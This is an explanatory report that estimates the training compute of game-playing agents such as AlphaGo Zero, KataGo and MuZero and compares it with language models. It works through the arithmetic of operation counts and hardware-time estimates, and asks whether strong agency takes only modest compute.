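# Training compute of game-playing and robot control agents compared with language models

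## The claim and how training compute is counted

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system. It is a crude measure of effort, but it allows comparisons between systems as different as a Go program, a racing drone and a chatbot.

Between 2017 and 2023, six systems reached expert to superhuman level at tasks that require long sequences of decisions: AlphaGo Zero at Go; MuZero at Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games; OpenAI Five at the team game Dota 2; AlphaStar at the strategy game StarCraft II; Gran Turismo Sophy at simulated car racing; and Swift at racing real drones. All six learned largely by trial and error. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn mostly by predicting text, and the largest have taken far more computation to train.

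The contrast suggests a claim with three parts: these agents pursued goals strongly, their training compute was modest, and agency in general therefore takes little compute. Each part needs a separate test because each depends on a different kind of evidence. Match records and race results show how strongly an agent pursued its goal. Estimating the compute takes arithmetic and some guesswork about hardware. The conclusion about agency in general extrapolates from a handful of games and races to everything else an agent might do, and someone can accept the first two parts and still reject it.

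### Who argues for it and who against

Different papers support different parts of the claim. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which warns against building highly capable agents, counts a chess-playing AI as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. This example shows the direction of the AI's behaviour but not its strength. *Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2023) classifies systems that win at Go or play computer games as narrow artificial intelligence, and says their success depends on someone specifying the task precisely, for instance with a calculable measure of success. Games have such a measure, but founding a company doesn't, or at least not one that gives feedback often enough to learn from.

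Aguirre's later writing comes closest to describing the training compute as "modest". *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human* on limiting AI, places game-playing systems well inside the compute limits he proposes, and describes AlphaGo, the 2016 forerunner of AlphaGo Zero, as "capable but narrow and very controllable". His numerical example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and by his figure took a hundred-thousandth of the operations used to train the language model GPT-4. AlphaFold is not an agent, though, so the example shows that narrow systems can take little compute to train, but not that agents can.

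*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) has the opposite emphasis. It attributes AlphaGo's success partly to vastly more computation than was available to Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The two accounts don't really contradict each other, because whether compute is "modest" depends on the comparison. The game agents used far more than a 1990s chess computer, and probably far more than most other AI systems of their own day. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's inputs, studied more than 120 systems in *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022). It found that a group of large corporate projects broke away from the main trend around 2015 and 2016, with 100 to 1,000 times the training compute of ordinary systems of the same year. The study's examples of the companies behind such projects are DeepMind and OpenAI,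 which between them built four of the six agents. The description "modest" looks plausible only in comparison with later language models.

The boldest version of the conclusion is a guess in *Foom & Doom 1*, a 2025 essay, that developers could train a human-level AI from scratch on something like one consumer gaming graphics card, with 1,000 times less compute than language models took in 2022. The guess comes largely from opinions about what the human brain computes, and the essay leaves the defence of the guess to other writing. It doesn't depend on any results from game-playing agents, so it can't count as a lesson from them.

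By contrast, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* holds that more dangerous plans require more compute, so the risk from agents grows with the computation behind them. This argument rests on plausibility, without measurements. Measurements do exist for the narrower claim that playing one game better takes more training resources. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) recounts that the Elo rating of AlphaZero, a close relative of AlphaGo Zero, follows power laws in training resources. Elo measures playing strength from wins and losses, and each further step up in strength takes a multiple of the resources that came before. The ratings don't measure whether a better player is also more of an agent.

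*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) recommends strict controls on the resources needed to build capable long-term planning agents. Other proposals would cap training compute, and Keep The Future Human's *Compute accounting technical details* gives 10^27 operations as an example of a cap. Both approaches work only if such agents need a lot of the controlled resources. If developers can train strong agents with far less compute than the cap allows, the cap won't prevent them from doing so.

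### How an agent learns, and what makes it one

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions that lead to more reward become more likely. For example, in a game with five sticks, two players take turns removing one, two or three, and whoever takes the last stick wins. A win gives a reward of 1 and a loss gives 0.

The agent's policy is the function that maps what it observes (how many sticks remain) to what it does (how many it takes). In a large system the policy is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions, and training adjusts the numbers in that chain, called weights. In self-play the opponent is a copy of the agent or an earlier version of it, so at first both sides play at random. A first player who takes one stick then wins two games in three, while one who takes two or three wins half the time. Training therefore makes the policy more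 likely to take one. As both copies improve, the difference in win rates grows, until taking one stick wins every game and taking two or three wins none.

Many agents also have a value network, which estimates the chance that the player whose turn it is will win from a given position. For a player facing four sticks, the right estimate is one in three while both players move at random, and it falls to zero as the opponent learns. A good value network lets the agent judge a move without playing the game out. Some agents also use it to search. Before each move, they run their networks on many possible continuations and pick the most promising one. This search greatly affects the compute total.

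The stick player counts as a goal-directed agent under the test in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which requires only a preference for one outcome over another, other things equal. That test is too weak for the claim at issue, which is about strong pursuit of goals. A more useful working definition of goal-directed agency is choosing actions over many steps to bring about an outcome, and adjusting them when circumstances or opponents change. The five-stick game requires little of this, since it ends in a few moves and a lookup table with five rows solves it.

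*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) gives a stricter definition, under which a policy is goal-directed if it is well modelled as near-optimal for many sparse reward functions, which give reward in only a few situations. It also cautions that earlier formal definitions are hard to compute in realistic settings and have mostly been used only in toy ones. The working definition is looser, but anyone can use a match record to check whether an agent meets it.

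The definition also deliberately leaves out breadth, because requiring it would rule out in advance every game agent as a strong agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes agency as a matter of degree with three components: goal-directedness, intelligence, and affordances, which are the range of actions open to the system. A Go program may pursue victory relentlessly over two hundred moves and still have almost no affordances, since it can only place a stone or pass.

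The paper's account of language models complicates the comparison. It holds that a model that has only learned to predict human text is not goal-directed, and that developers usually add goal-directedness afterwards through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text, therefore uses compute mostly to acquire knowledge, while a game agent uses nearly all of its training compute to learn to pursue one objective. So when a language model takes more compute to train, some of the difference comes from learning about the world rather than from becoming an agent.

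### Units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or a multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, is the speed of a processor. The petaflop/s-day, common in papers from the late 2010s, is the work of a machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for one day:

10^15 FLOP/s × 86,400 s = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP

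Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide to the methods below, rounds this to 10^20, which overstates it by about 16 per cent. Miscounting multiply-adds can cause a larger error. A multiply-add is a multiplication followed by an addition, which chips often carry out as a single instruction. It is two FLOP, but some measuring software counts it as one, so a reader who doesn't check which count was used can be off by a factor of two.

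Training compute excludes the computation used to run the finished system, which is a serious omission for some agents. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that modern agents with reasoning and planning abilities depend heavily on computation at the time of use, so training compute is a weaker guide to whether they are acceptable. A Go program that searches before every move is an early example of this dependence.

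### Two ways to estimate the total

Operation counting starts from the network. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, and it takes roughly two FLOP per connection, one to multiply and one to add. To learn from an example, the computer then makes a backward pass, working out how each weight should change. For most layers this involves two calculations, one for the layer's own weights and one for the error signal that it hands to the layer before, and each costs about as much as the forward pass. One forward plus two backward makes three:

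training compute ≈ 3 × forward-pass operations × examples

If training goes through the same data several times, each repeat counts as another example. Epoch AI works the formula through for an early Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A forward pass takes about 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP per token (a word or piece of a word), and training ran for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each:

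3 × 3.1 × 10^8 × 25,000 × 300,000 ≈ 7 × 10^18 FLOP

The factor of 3 is a rule of thumb. Epoch AI puts the ratio of backward to forward work between 1 and 3, depending on the layer and on how many examples the computer processes at once. A more common source of error is using the number of weights in place of the number of connections. The two are about equal in a plain network, but networks that process images or game boards apply the same small set of weights at every position, so they do far more arithmetic than a plain network with the same number of weights.

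A hardware-time estimate ignores the network and starts from the machines:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure. Utilisation is the share of it that training actually uses, and it is always well below one, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI's example is Image GPT, an image-generating model from OpenAI that took about 2,500 days of work on a single V100, a graphics processor (GPU) with a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At 30 per cent utilisation:

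2,500 × 86,400 s × 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Epoch AI reports that the two methods usually agree within a factor of about 2, and in its own comparison they never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. But the comparison covered only a few models with enough published detail to apply both methods, and estimates are less reliable when that detail is missing. For utilisation, the guide recommends 0.3 for large language models and 0.4 for other networks, whereas the 2022 study of trends often assumed 0.1. That choice alone can change an estimate by a factor of four.

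The number format can change a hardware-based estimate further, because chips run faster on 16-bit numbers than on more precise 32-bit ones. In Epoch AI's averages for 2018 hardware, the 16-bit peak is 1.10 × 10^14 FLOP/s, nearly twelve times the 32-bit peak of 9.37 × 10^12 FLOP/s. An analyst who doesn't know which format a laboratory used in 2018 could therefore be off by more than a factor of ten. Epoch AI prefers counting operations when both methods are possible.

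Both methods normally cover only the final training run. Developers train many versions of a system before the one they publish, and Epoch AI advises leaving out these trial runs, though it advises counting pretraining. Trial runs are left out because reproducing the system requires only the final run, and papers seldom report how much compute the others used. Published figures are therefore lower than the total compute used by the project. This would distort a comparison between game agents and language models only if one side needed more trial runs than the other, and few developers publish enough information to tell.

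### Why reinforcement learning is harder to count

People wrote a language model's training data before training began, and compute estimates don't include their effort. A self-play agent has to make its own data by playing, so its training compute includes acting compute (running the network to choose actions), learning compute (updating the weights) and simulating compute (running the game or physics engine). The formula with the 3 in it counts only learning compute. A hardware-time estimate counts everything the listed chips did, but papers are more likely to list the GPUs than the CPUs that ran the game.

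How much this matters depends on the task. Suppose an agent has a small network that takes 2 × 10^6 FLOP per forward pass. It plays a million games of 100 moves, or 10^8 moves in all, and learns once from each. Learning then costs 3 × 2 × 10^6 × 10^8 = 6 × 10^14 FLOP. Acting costs one forward pass per move, 2 × 10^14 FLOP, unless the agent searches; if it evaluates 50 positions before each move, acting costs 50 times as much. Let the simulator take 10^5 operations per move for a board game and 2 × 10^7 for a game with realistic physics. (All of these numbers are invented, and the totals are own arithmetic.)

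| | Board game, no search | Board game, 50 positions searched per move | Physics game, no search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 6 × 10^14 | 6 × 10^14 | 6 × 10^14 |
| Acting | 2 × 10^14 | 1 × 10^16 | 2 × 10^14 |
| Simulating | 1 × 10^13 | 1 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^15 |
| Total | 8.1 × 10^14 | 1.06 × 10^16 | 2.8 × 10^15 |
| Learning as share of total | 74% | 6% | 21% |

All three agents use the same amount of compute for learning, but their total compute differs by a factor of 13. The shares can also vary for the same game. If the physics-game agent stored its experience and learned from each move ten times, learning would rise to 6 × 10^15 FLOP and make up 73 per cent of the new total.

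Go roughly matches the middle column. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that the rules of Go fit on one page of code, while playing well takes a comparatively large network. Almost all the compute goes to choosing moves rather than simulating the game.

Projects seldom publish a breakdown of their training costs, but there is one for OpenAI Five. Chan, Farhi and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimate that about 30 per cent of the money went on GPUs that updated the network, 30 per cent on GPUs that ran it to choose actions, 30 per cent on CPUs that ran the games, and 10 per cent on overheads. Their compute figure covers only the updating. Simulation would make up much less than 30 per cent of the FLOP, because a dollar spent on CPUs buys far fewer floating-point operations than a dollar spent on GPUs, and much of a game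 engine's work is integer arithmetic, which doesn't count as FLOP. Leaving out action selection matters more, because about as many GPUs chose actions as updated the network.

Whether to count the compute used for acting is partly a matter of convention. Chan and colleagues left it out to keep their figure comparable with earlier published ones. Keep The Future Human's accounting rules count every computation that shaped the final model, including data preparation and the generation of any synthetic data by another model, though they too exclude trials that people looked at and threw away. Under those rules, the total includes the compute for the millions of games in self-play.

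The wider count is the better test of whether agency took little compute to develop. An agent that learns by self-play has to act in order to learn, so the compute used for acting is part of its training compute. Leaving it out would make the "modest" half of the claim true only because of how the compute was counted. Simulation belongs in the total too in principle, but the best available figure is often a number of ordinary processors and a number of days. It is more honest to report that figure beside the total than to force a conversion to FLOP.

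## AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. The program learned Go from the rules alone, starting with random moves. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. It searched about 1,600 continuations before each move in its practice games, and this search accounts for almost all of its training compute.

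In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to control more of the board. A player has up to 362 choices per turn (361 points and a pass), and games often last about 200 moves, so no computer can check every possible sequence of moves.

### Tree search

Monte Carlo tree search samples a small number of continuations, focusing mostly on the ones that look best so far. In AlphaGo Zero, a single neural network guides the search. For any position, it outputs a probability for each possible move (the policy) and a value between −1 (certain loss) and +1 (certain win).

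The search builds a tree with the current position at the root and possible moves as branches. It keeps three numbers for each move: P, the network's probability for it; N, the number of times the search has tried it; and Q, the average value of the positions found beyond it. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a cycle, called a simulation, that works as follows:

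1. Start at the root and keep following the move with the highest Q + U, until the path reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. Run the network once on the new position.
3. Carry the resulting value back along the path, adding one to each N and updating each Q.

U is a bonus for moves that the network likes but the search has so far neglected, with c a constant:

U = c × P × √(total visits to all moves) / (1 + N)

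As an invented example, suppose the search has made 100 visits, 80 to move A and 20 to move B, with c set to 1. Move A has Q = 0.50 and P = 0.6, so its bonus is 0.6 × 10 / 81 ≈ 0.07 and its total is 0.57. Move B has Q = 0.45 and P = 0.4, so its bonus is 0.4 × 10 / 21 ≈ 0.19 and its total is 0.64. The next simulation tries B, although A has the higher average. If simulations of B keep returning low values, its Q falls and the search returns to A.

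After 1,600 simulations, the program makes its move. For the first 30 moves of a practice game, it picks moves at random, with probability proportional to their visit counts, so that the games differ. After that, it plays the most visited move. The search requires exact knowledge of the rules, which MuZero later replaced with a learned model. The compute estimate relies on step 2, where each simulation runs the network once, so one move takes about 1,600 forward passes.

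### The training loop

When a practice game ends, the program stores every position from it together with two facts: the share of visits that the search gave to each move (π) and which side won (z). Training then adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises errors in v, the prediction of the winner. The second penalises differences between the policy p and the move probabilities from the search. The third keeps the weights θ small, and its constant c is different from the one in U.

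The training loop works because the search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. Training the network to imitate the search makes it stronger, and a stronger network improves the next search. At the start, the network's outputs are noise, and the only real information comes from the final scores of random games.

Three processes ran side by side. The best network so far played against itself, 25,000 games at a time. 64 GPUs updated the weights using positions drawn from the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 updates, the new network played 400 games against the current best one and replaced it if it won more than 55 per cent.

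DeepMind also trained an identical network on human experts' moves to see what the program lost by learning without them. That network predicted expert moves better, but the self-taught player was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. So using human games would have saved less than a day of training on well over a thousand chips.

### The two runs and what they beat

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice from scratch. The networks consist mainly of residual blocks, each a pair of layers with a shortcut that adds the block's input to its output.

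| | 3-day run | 40-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Residual blocks, as stated | 20 | 40 |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Weight updates (2,048 positions each) | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
| Opponent in the final match | AlphaGo Lee | AlphaGo Master |
| Result | 100–0 | 89–11 |

AlphaGo Lee is the version that beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. The 3-day run overtook it after 36 hours. At the end of that run, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the time limits of the Lee Sedol match, using a single machine with four TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) while AlphaGo Lee used 48. AlphaGo Master, the 40-day run's opponent, had learned from human games before it started self-play, and in January 2017 it beat leading professionals 60–0 online. Silver and colleagues report no games between AlphaGo Zero and people, but its wins against programs that had already beaten the best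 humans are strong evidence that it was superhuman.

The finished program also needed search to play well. In a tournament with five seconds per move, the 40-day version reached an Elo rating of 5,185, against 4,858 for AlphaGo Master and 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. The same network without search rated 3,055, slightly below the 2015 version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui. Search therefore added about 2,100 points, on a scale where a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to win three games in four.

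### Counting the operations

The published details are enough for an operation count (own arithmetic throughout). The larger network has one input layer followed by 39 residual blocks, which makes 78 large layers; the paper's figure of 40 blocks evidently includes the input layer. At each of the 361 points, each of those layers combines a 3 × 3 patch of 256 numbers per point into 256 new numbers:

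3 × 3 × 256 × 256 × 361 ≈ 2.13 × 10^8 multiply-adds = 4.26 × 10^8 FLOP

78 × 4.26 × 10^8 ≈ 3.32 × 10^10 FLOP per network evaluation

The input layer and the two outputs add about 0.1 per cent. Counting weights instead of connections would give a figure that is too low by a factor of 361.

The paper doesn't give the average length of a practice game. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018), a blog post that tried to price the project, uses 211 moves. With that figure, choosing moves in the 40-day run took:

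3.32 × 10^10 × 1,600 × 211 × 29,000,000 ≈ 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP

Updating the weights took far less:

3 × 3.32 × 10^10 × 2,048 × 3,100,000 ≈ 6.3 × 10^20 FLOP

Weight updates account for about 0.2 per cent of AlphaGo Zero's training compute. Counting only those updates, as OpenAI did for OpenAI Five, would understate the total by a factor of about 500.

The 3-day run's network has 19 residual blocks after its input layer, so each evaluation takes about 1.62 × 10^10 FLOP. Choosing moves took 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP, and learning took 7 × 10^19. The longer run used 12 times as much compute as the 3-day run, whose version had already beaten AlphaGo Lee 100–0. About 3 × 10^22 FLOP is therefore the better estimate of the compute used to reach superhuman Go in 2017, while the longer run's total is the compute used for the strongest version.

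In addition to the self-play games, the evaluator played 400 games for each of 3,100 checkpoints, or 1.24 million games in total. These games add about 4 per cent to the compute for the 40-day run. They still used more than 20 times as much compute as all the weight updates.

Other details lower the total. After each move, the program kept the part of the search tree below that move. If the 1,600 simulations include those carried over from earlier searches, fewer of them were new. The 40-day version also had a transposition table, which recognises positions already reached by a different order of moves, so the program does not have to evaluate them again. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, takes 20 per cent off a similar count for another program to account for such savings. The same reduction would bring the 40-day run down to 2.6 × 10^23.

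Game length is probably the largest uncertainty. The program shortened games by resigning when it had clearly lost, but it played a random tenth of games to the end, up to 722 moves, to check that it wasn't resigning too early.

### How many chips it used

A hardware-time estimate needs the number of chips, and DeepMind didn't publish it. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, call the total cost unknown for this reason. But the number of searches running at once follows from the games played and the time per search, which was about 0.4 seconds in the 3-day run:

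4,900,000 games × 211 moves × 0.4 s ÷ 259,200 s ≈ 1,595 searches at once

*How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* estimates that repeating the 40-day run would cost about $35 million at March 2018 rental prices. It assumes that each search ran on a machine with four TPUs, for a total of 6,380 TPUs. That assumption is doubtful, because DeepMind's paper describes a four-TPU machine for matches but doesn't say that the self-play games used one.

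AlphaZero, the successor that DeepMind announced two months later, allows a check because details of its training hardware are public. It used one general method for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), with a separate training run for each. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports that 5,000 first-generation TPUs played games and 64 second-generation TPUs updated the weights. The last two columns of the table are this report's own calculations, which count each player's turn as one move and assume that each search ran on one chip.

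| AlphaZero run | Hours | Games | Time for 800 simulations | Implied moves per game | FLOP for choosing moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 34 | 21 million | 0.20 s | 146 | 4 × 10^22 |
| Shogi | 12 | 24 million | 0.08 s | 113 | 8 × 10^21 |
| Chess | 9 | 44 million | 0.04 s | 92 | 9 × 10^21 |

All three lengths are believable. If each search had needed four chips, the average game would have lasted only 36 moves in Go and 23 in chess. Those are far too short, so AlphaZero almost certainly ran one search per chip. In Go, it ran 800 simulations in 0.2 seconds, the same rate as the 1,600 in 0.4 seconds of AlphaGo Zero's 3-day run, which used a network of the same size. AlphaGo Zero probably used one chip per search as well, or about 1,600 chips in all, which would lower the blog post's $35 million figure to about $9 million.

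For the 40-day run, the blog post assumes that a network twice as deep takes twice as long per search, which implies about 1,416 searches at once. Google rated its first-generation TPU at 9.2 × 10^13 operations per second. With one chip per search and 40 per cent utilisation:

1,416 × 40 × 86,400 s × 9.2 × 10^13 × 0.4 ≈ 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP

With four chips per search, the result would be 7.2 × 10^23, so the operation count lies between the one-chip and four-chip estimates. The count fits the one-chip case if utilisation was about 72 per cent. That is high, but AlphaZero's published speed in Go implies about 70 per cent on the same kind of chip.

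The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because the number of chips was calculated from the same number of games and the same guess of 211 moves per game. An error in that guess would affect both methods equally. AlphaZero's figure of 146 moves per game suggests that 211 may be too high. If AlphaGo Zero's practice games were as short as AlphaZero's, the 40-day total would fall to about 2.2 × 10^23.

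The first-generation TPU works on 8-bit integers, so its operations aren't floating-point, but the convention is to count them anyway. Epoch AI's database includes integer operations without adjusting for precision, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the database.

### Published estimates

Training AlphaGo Zero took at least 1,600 to 1,750 petaflop/s-days, or about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, according to a rough estimate based on OpenAI's survey of large training runs, *AI and compute* (2018). The survey plots AlphaGo Zero on a chart but does not state its total. It does give 0.0054 to 0.0058 petaflop/s-days for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and reports a more than 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero.

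The operation count above equals about 3,800 petaflop/s-days, a little over twice OpenAI's figure. OpenAI aimed to be correct within a factor of 2 to 3, so the two figures are compatible. The survey doesn't include its calculation for AlphaGo Zero, so the cause of the gap is unclear. Assuming games of 146 moves would lower the count to 2,600. Counting each multiply-add as one operation would lower it to about 1,900 and close most of the gap, but the survey's stated method counts each as two.

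Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* identifies AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as the first models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, over ten times as much as any earlier model. The operation count and OpenAI's figure are both above 10^23. About 3 × 10^23 FLOP is a reasonable estimate for the 40-day run, though the true figure could easily be half that. Epoch AI allows for an error of a factor of three in either direction even in the estimates it is most confident in.

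### How far the cost fell

Facebook's researchers rebuilt the method and released it as ELF OpenGo. Training used 2,000 V100 GPUs to play about 20 million games over 16 days. The network was the same size as the one in AlphaGo Zero's 3-day run, and Tian and colleagues judge that the program passed human level after nine days. An early version won all 20 games against four professionals from the world's top 30. The professionals had unlimited time, while the program took about 50 seconds per move on a single GPU. The final version was about 150 Elo points stronger than that early version.

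Because the number of GPUs is public, ELF OpenGo gives a better test of the two estimation methods than AlphaGo Zero does. With 211 moves per game, the operation count is 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The hardware-time estimate, at 40 per cent utilisation, is:

2,000 × 16 × 86,400 s × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP

The two estimates agree within 30 per cent, which supports using the same kind of count for AlphaGo Zero. They also show that training a superhuman Go agent took no less compute by the time of ELF OpenGo, which used about four times as much as AlphaGo Zero's 3-day run.

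The large saving came with KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu wrote at the trading firm Jane Street. Like its predecessors it started from random play and used no human games. Wu trained it for 19 days on about 27 V100s:

27 × 19 × 86,400 s × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP

KataGo won between 60 and 64 per cent of games against ELF OpenGo's final network in three matches of 400 games each. Wu claims that KataGo used about 50 times less compute than ELF OpenGo, and two measures support this. The first is GPU time, which was 1.4 GPU-years for KataGo and 74 for ELF OpenGo. The second is the number of network evaluations during self-play, weighted by network size, which removes most of the effect of differences in hardware and engineering.

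KataGo saved compute partly by searching less. Each game gives only one result for training the value estimate, so that estimate improves fastest with many quick games, while the policy needs deep searches to imitate. For most of its training, KataGo ran a full search of up to 1,000 simulations on a random quarter of its moves and a quick search of up to 200 on the rest, and it learned only from the full searches. It therefore averaged at most 400 simulations per move, compared with 1,600 for ELF OpenGo. KataGo also started with a six-block network and moved to larger ones during training, so its early games took less compute.

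To see what each technique contributed, Wu ran two-day training runs with one of them removed and estimated how much longer the program then took to reach the same strength:

| Technique removed | Increase in training time |
|---|---|
| Predicting the final score and who will own each point | 1.65× |
| Layers that summarise the whole board | 1.60× |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55× |
| Mixing full and quick searches | 1.37× |
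| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30× |
| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves, then leaving wasted tries out of the training data | 1.25× |

The first technique helps because a wrong prediction about who will own a corner shows where on the board the game went wrong, which a loss alone doesn't. Wu classes both this technique and the special inputs as specific to Go. Their speedup factors multiply to about 2.6, and those of the four general techniques multiply to about 3.6.

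All six together give a factor of 9, well short of 50. Wu suspects that the short runs understate the benefit of several techniques, which was still growing after two days, and he attributes some of the rest to differences in engineering. He didn't have the resources to repeat the larger projects to check. So it isn't clear how much of the saving would carry over to a task less well understood than Go.

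Comparing KataGo with AlphaGo Zero is harder, since DeepMind never released its program and the two have not played each other. KataGo's 19-day run used about a twelfth of the compute of AlphaGo Zero's 3-day run and about 1/150 of the 40-day run's. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, puts KataGo's saving at 40-fold in *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), but isn't certain whether KataGo is stronger than AlphaGo Zero. Nobody can say how much of the difference in compute from the 40-day version is due to efficiency and how much to lower strength. Still, the comparison with ELF OpenGo shows that training compute depends heavily on method as well as on the skill achieved, and AlphaGo Zero's totals are better read as the compute DeepMind used to reach superhuman Go first than as the minimum required.

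KataGo's developers later used this efficiency to train stronger networks. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo's newest networks had taken over 15,000 V100-equivalent GPU-days to train, compared with 513 for the 19-day run. On the same assumptions as before, that is about 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP, more than twice the compute of AlphaGo Zero's 3-day run. Wu notes that several people have also used his code to train programs from scratch to strong or top amateur level within days on a single GPU.

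KataGo remains the usual reference point for self-play training with little compute. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) calls it the closest practical precedent for training a chess program this way, but cautions that the best division of effort may differ between the two games, because finishing more long games of Go is a different need from searching more chess positions thoroughly.

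## MuZero

MuZero, which DeepMind described in November 2019, plays Go, chess and shogi at least as well as AlphaZero, and also plays Atari video games. It looks ahead by searching within a model of each game that it learns itself, instead of using the game's rules. DeepMind trained a separate MuZero for each game, and a run for Go probably took about 80 times as much compute as a run for one Atari game.

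### Searching inside a learned model

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to work out the position after each imagined move, list the legal moves there, and detect when the game has ended. MuZero, introduced by Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, uses a neural network for all three. Outside the search, it still needs a game simulator to run the practice games, award the points and supply the legal moves in the current position.

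The network has three parts. For one move in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, they work like this:

1. The representation function turns the last 32 frames and the last 32 actions into a hidden state, s⁰, which is a 6 × 6 grid with 256 numbers at each point.
2. The prediction function reads s⁰ and outputs a probability for each joystick action (the policy) and an estimate of the points still to come (the value).
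3. The search picks an action to try, such as "left". The dynamics function takes s⁰ and "left", and outputs the reward it expects at once and a new hidden state, s¹.
4. The prediction function evaluates s¹, and the search carries the result back to the start.

Steps 3 and 4 make up one simulation. Later simulations go deeper, applying the dynamics function to s¹ or to states beyond it, and the real game stands still throughout. To score a path, the search adds up the predicted rewards (r) and the value (v) at the end, with a discount of 0.997 per step. If a path of two actions earns 10 points and then none, and ends in a state valued at 200, its score is:

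r¹ + 0.997 × r² + 0.997² × v² = 10 + 0 + 198.8 = 208.8

(The points are invented, and the superscripts on r and v are step numbers, not powers.) MuZero runs 50 simulations, then picks an action, favouring those the search tried most often, and repeats it for four frames.

Training replays short stretches of recorded games. Starting from a real position, the network applies its dynamics function five times, using the actions that the agent actually took, and training reduces the errors in its predictions:

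loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error) + c‖θ‖²

The sum covers the starting position and the next five steps. The policy target is the search's choice of moves, as in AlphaGo Zero. The loss doesn't require the hidden state to resemble the screen or the board, so the model can ignore any detail that doesn't affect rewards or decisions.

### Results

In Go, MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's rating, although its network used less computation per simulation (16 residual blocks instead of 20). In chess and shogi, it matched AlphaZero. The learned model also worked well in longer searches than those used in training. Training searches in Go took about 0.1 seconds, but MuZero still played about as well as a program that used the true rules when both had 10 seconds per move.

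Atari scores are usually scaled so that random play is 0 per cent and a human tester's score is 100 per cent. MuZero's median score over 57 games was 2,041 per cent, compared with 1,921 per cent for R2D2, the previous best agent, which has no learned model. MuZero beat the tester in 51 of the 57 games. In Montezuma's Revenge, where points come only after long sequences of correct actions, MuZero scored 0 and the tester scored 4,753.

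The tester is also a lower standard than the best human players. In Asteroids, the tester scored about 47,000 and MuZero about 679,000, but the human record is 10.5 million, according to the score tables in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023). MuZero's board game play can safely be called superhuman, but the term applies more loosely to its Atari results.

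Search helped much less in Atari than in Go. Scores stopped improving at around 100 simulations per move, and the trained agent played well with a single simulation, which means following its policy directly. In Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero learned an effective policy with six simulations per move during training, which is fewer than the number of available actions. More simulations gave much higher scores.

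### Compute for one Atari game

| | Each board game | Each Atari game |
|---|---|---|
| TPUs for learning | 16 | 8 |
| TPUs for self-play | 1,000 | 32 |
| Simulations per move | 800 | 50 |
| Weight updates | 1 million | 1 million |
| Samples per update | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Training time | not published | 12 hours |
| Practice | not published | 20 billion frames |

The Atari column contains enough for both kinds of estimate (own arithmetic throughout). The representation function does most of its work while shrinking a 96 × 96 image to the 6 × 6 grid, and takes about 1.02 × 10^10 FLOP. The dynamics function has about 33 large layers on the small grid:

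33 × 2 × (3 × 3 × 256 × 256 × 36) ≈ 1.4 × 10^9 FLOP

One move needs one run of the first and 50 of the second, or about 8 × 10^10 FLOP. Since MuZero holds each action for four frames, 20 billion frames make 5 billion moves:

Acting: 8 × 10^10 × 5 × 10^9 ≈ 4.0 × 10^20 FLOP

Learning: 3 × (1.02 × 10^10 + 5 × 1.4 × 10^9) × 1,024 × 1,000,000 ≈ 5.3 × 10^19 FLOP

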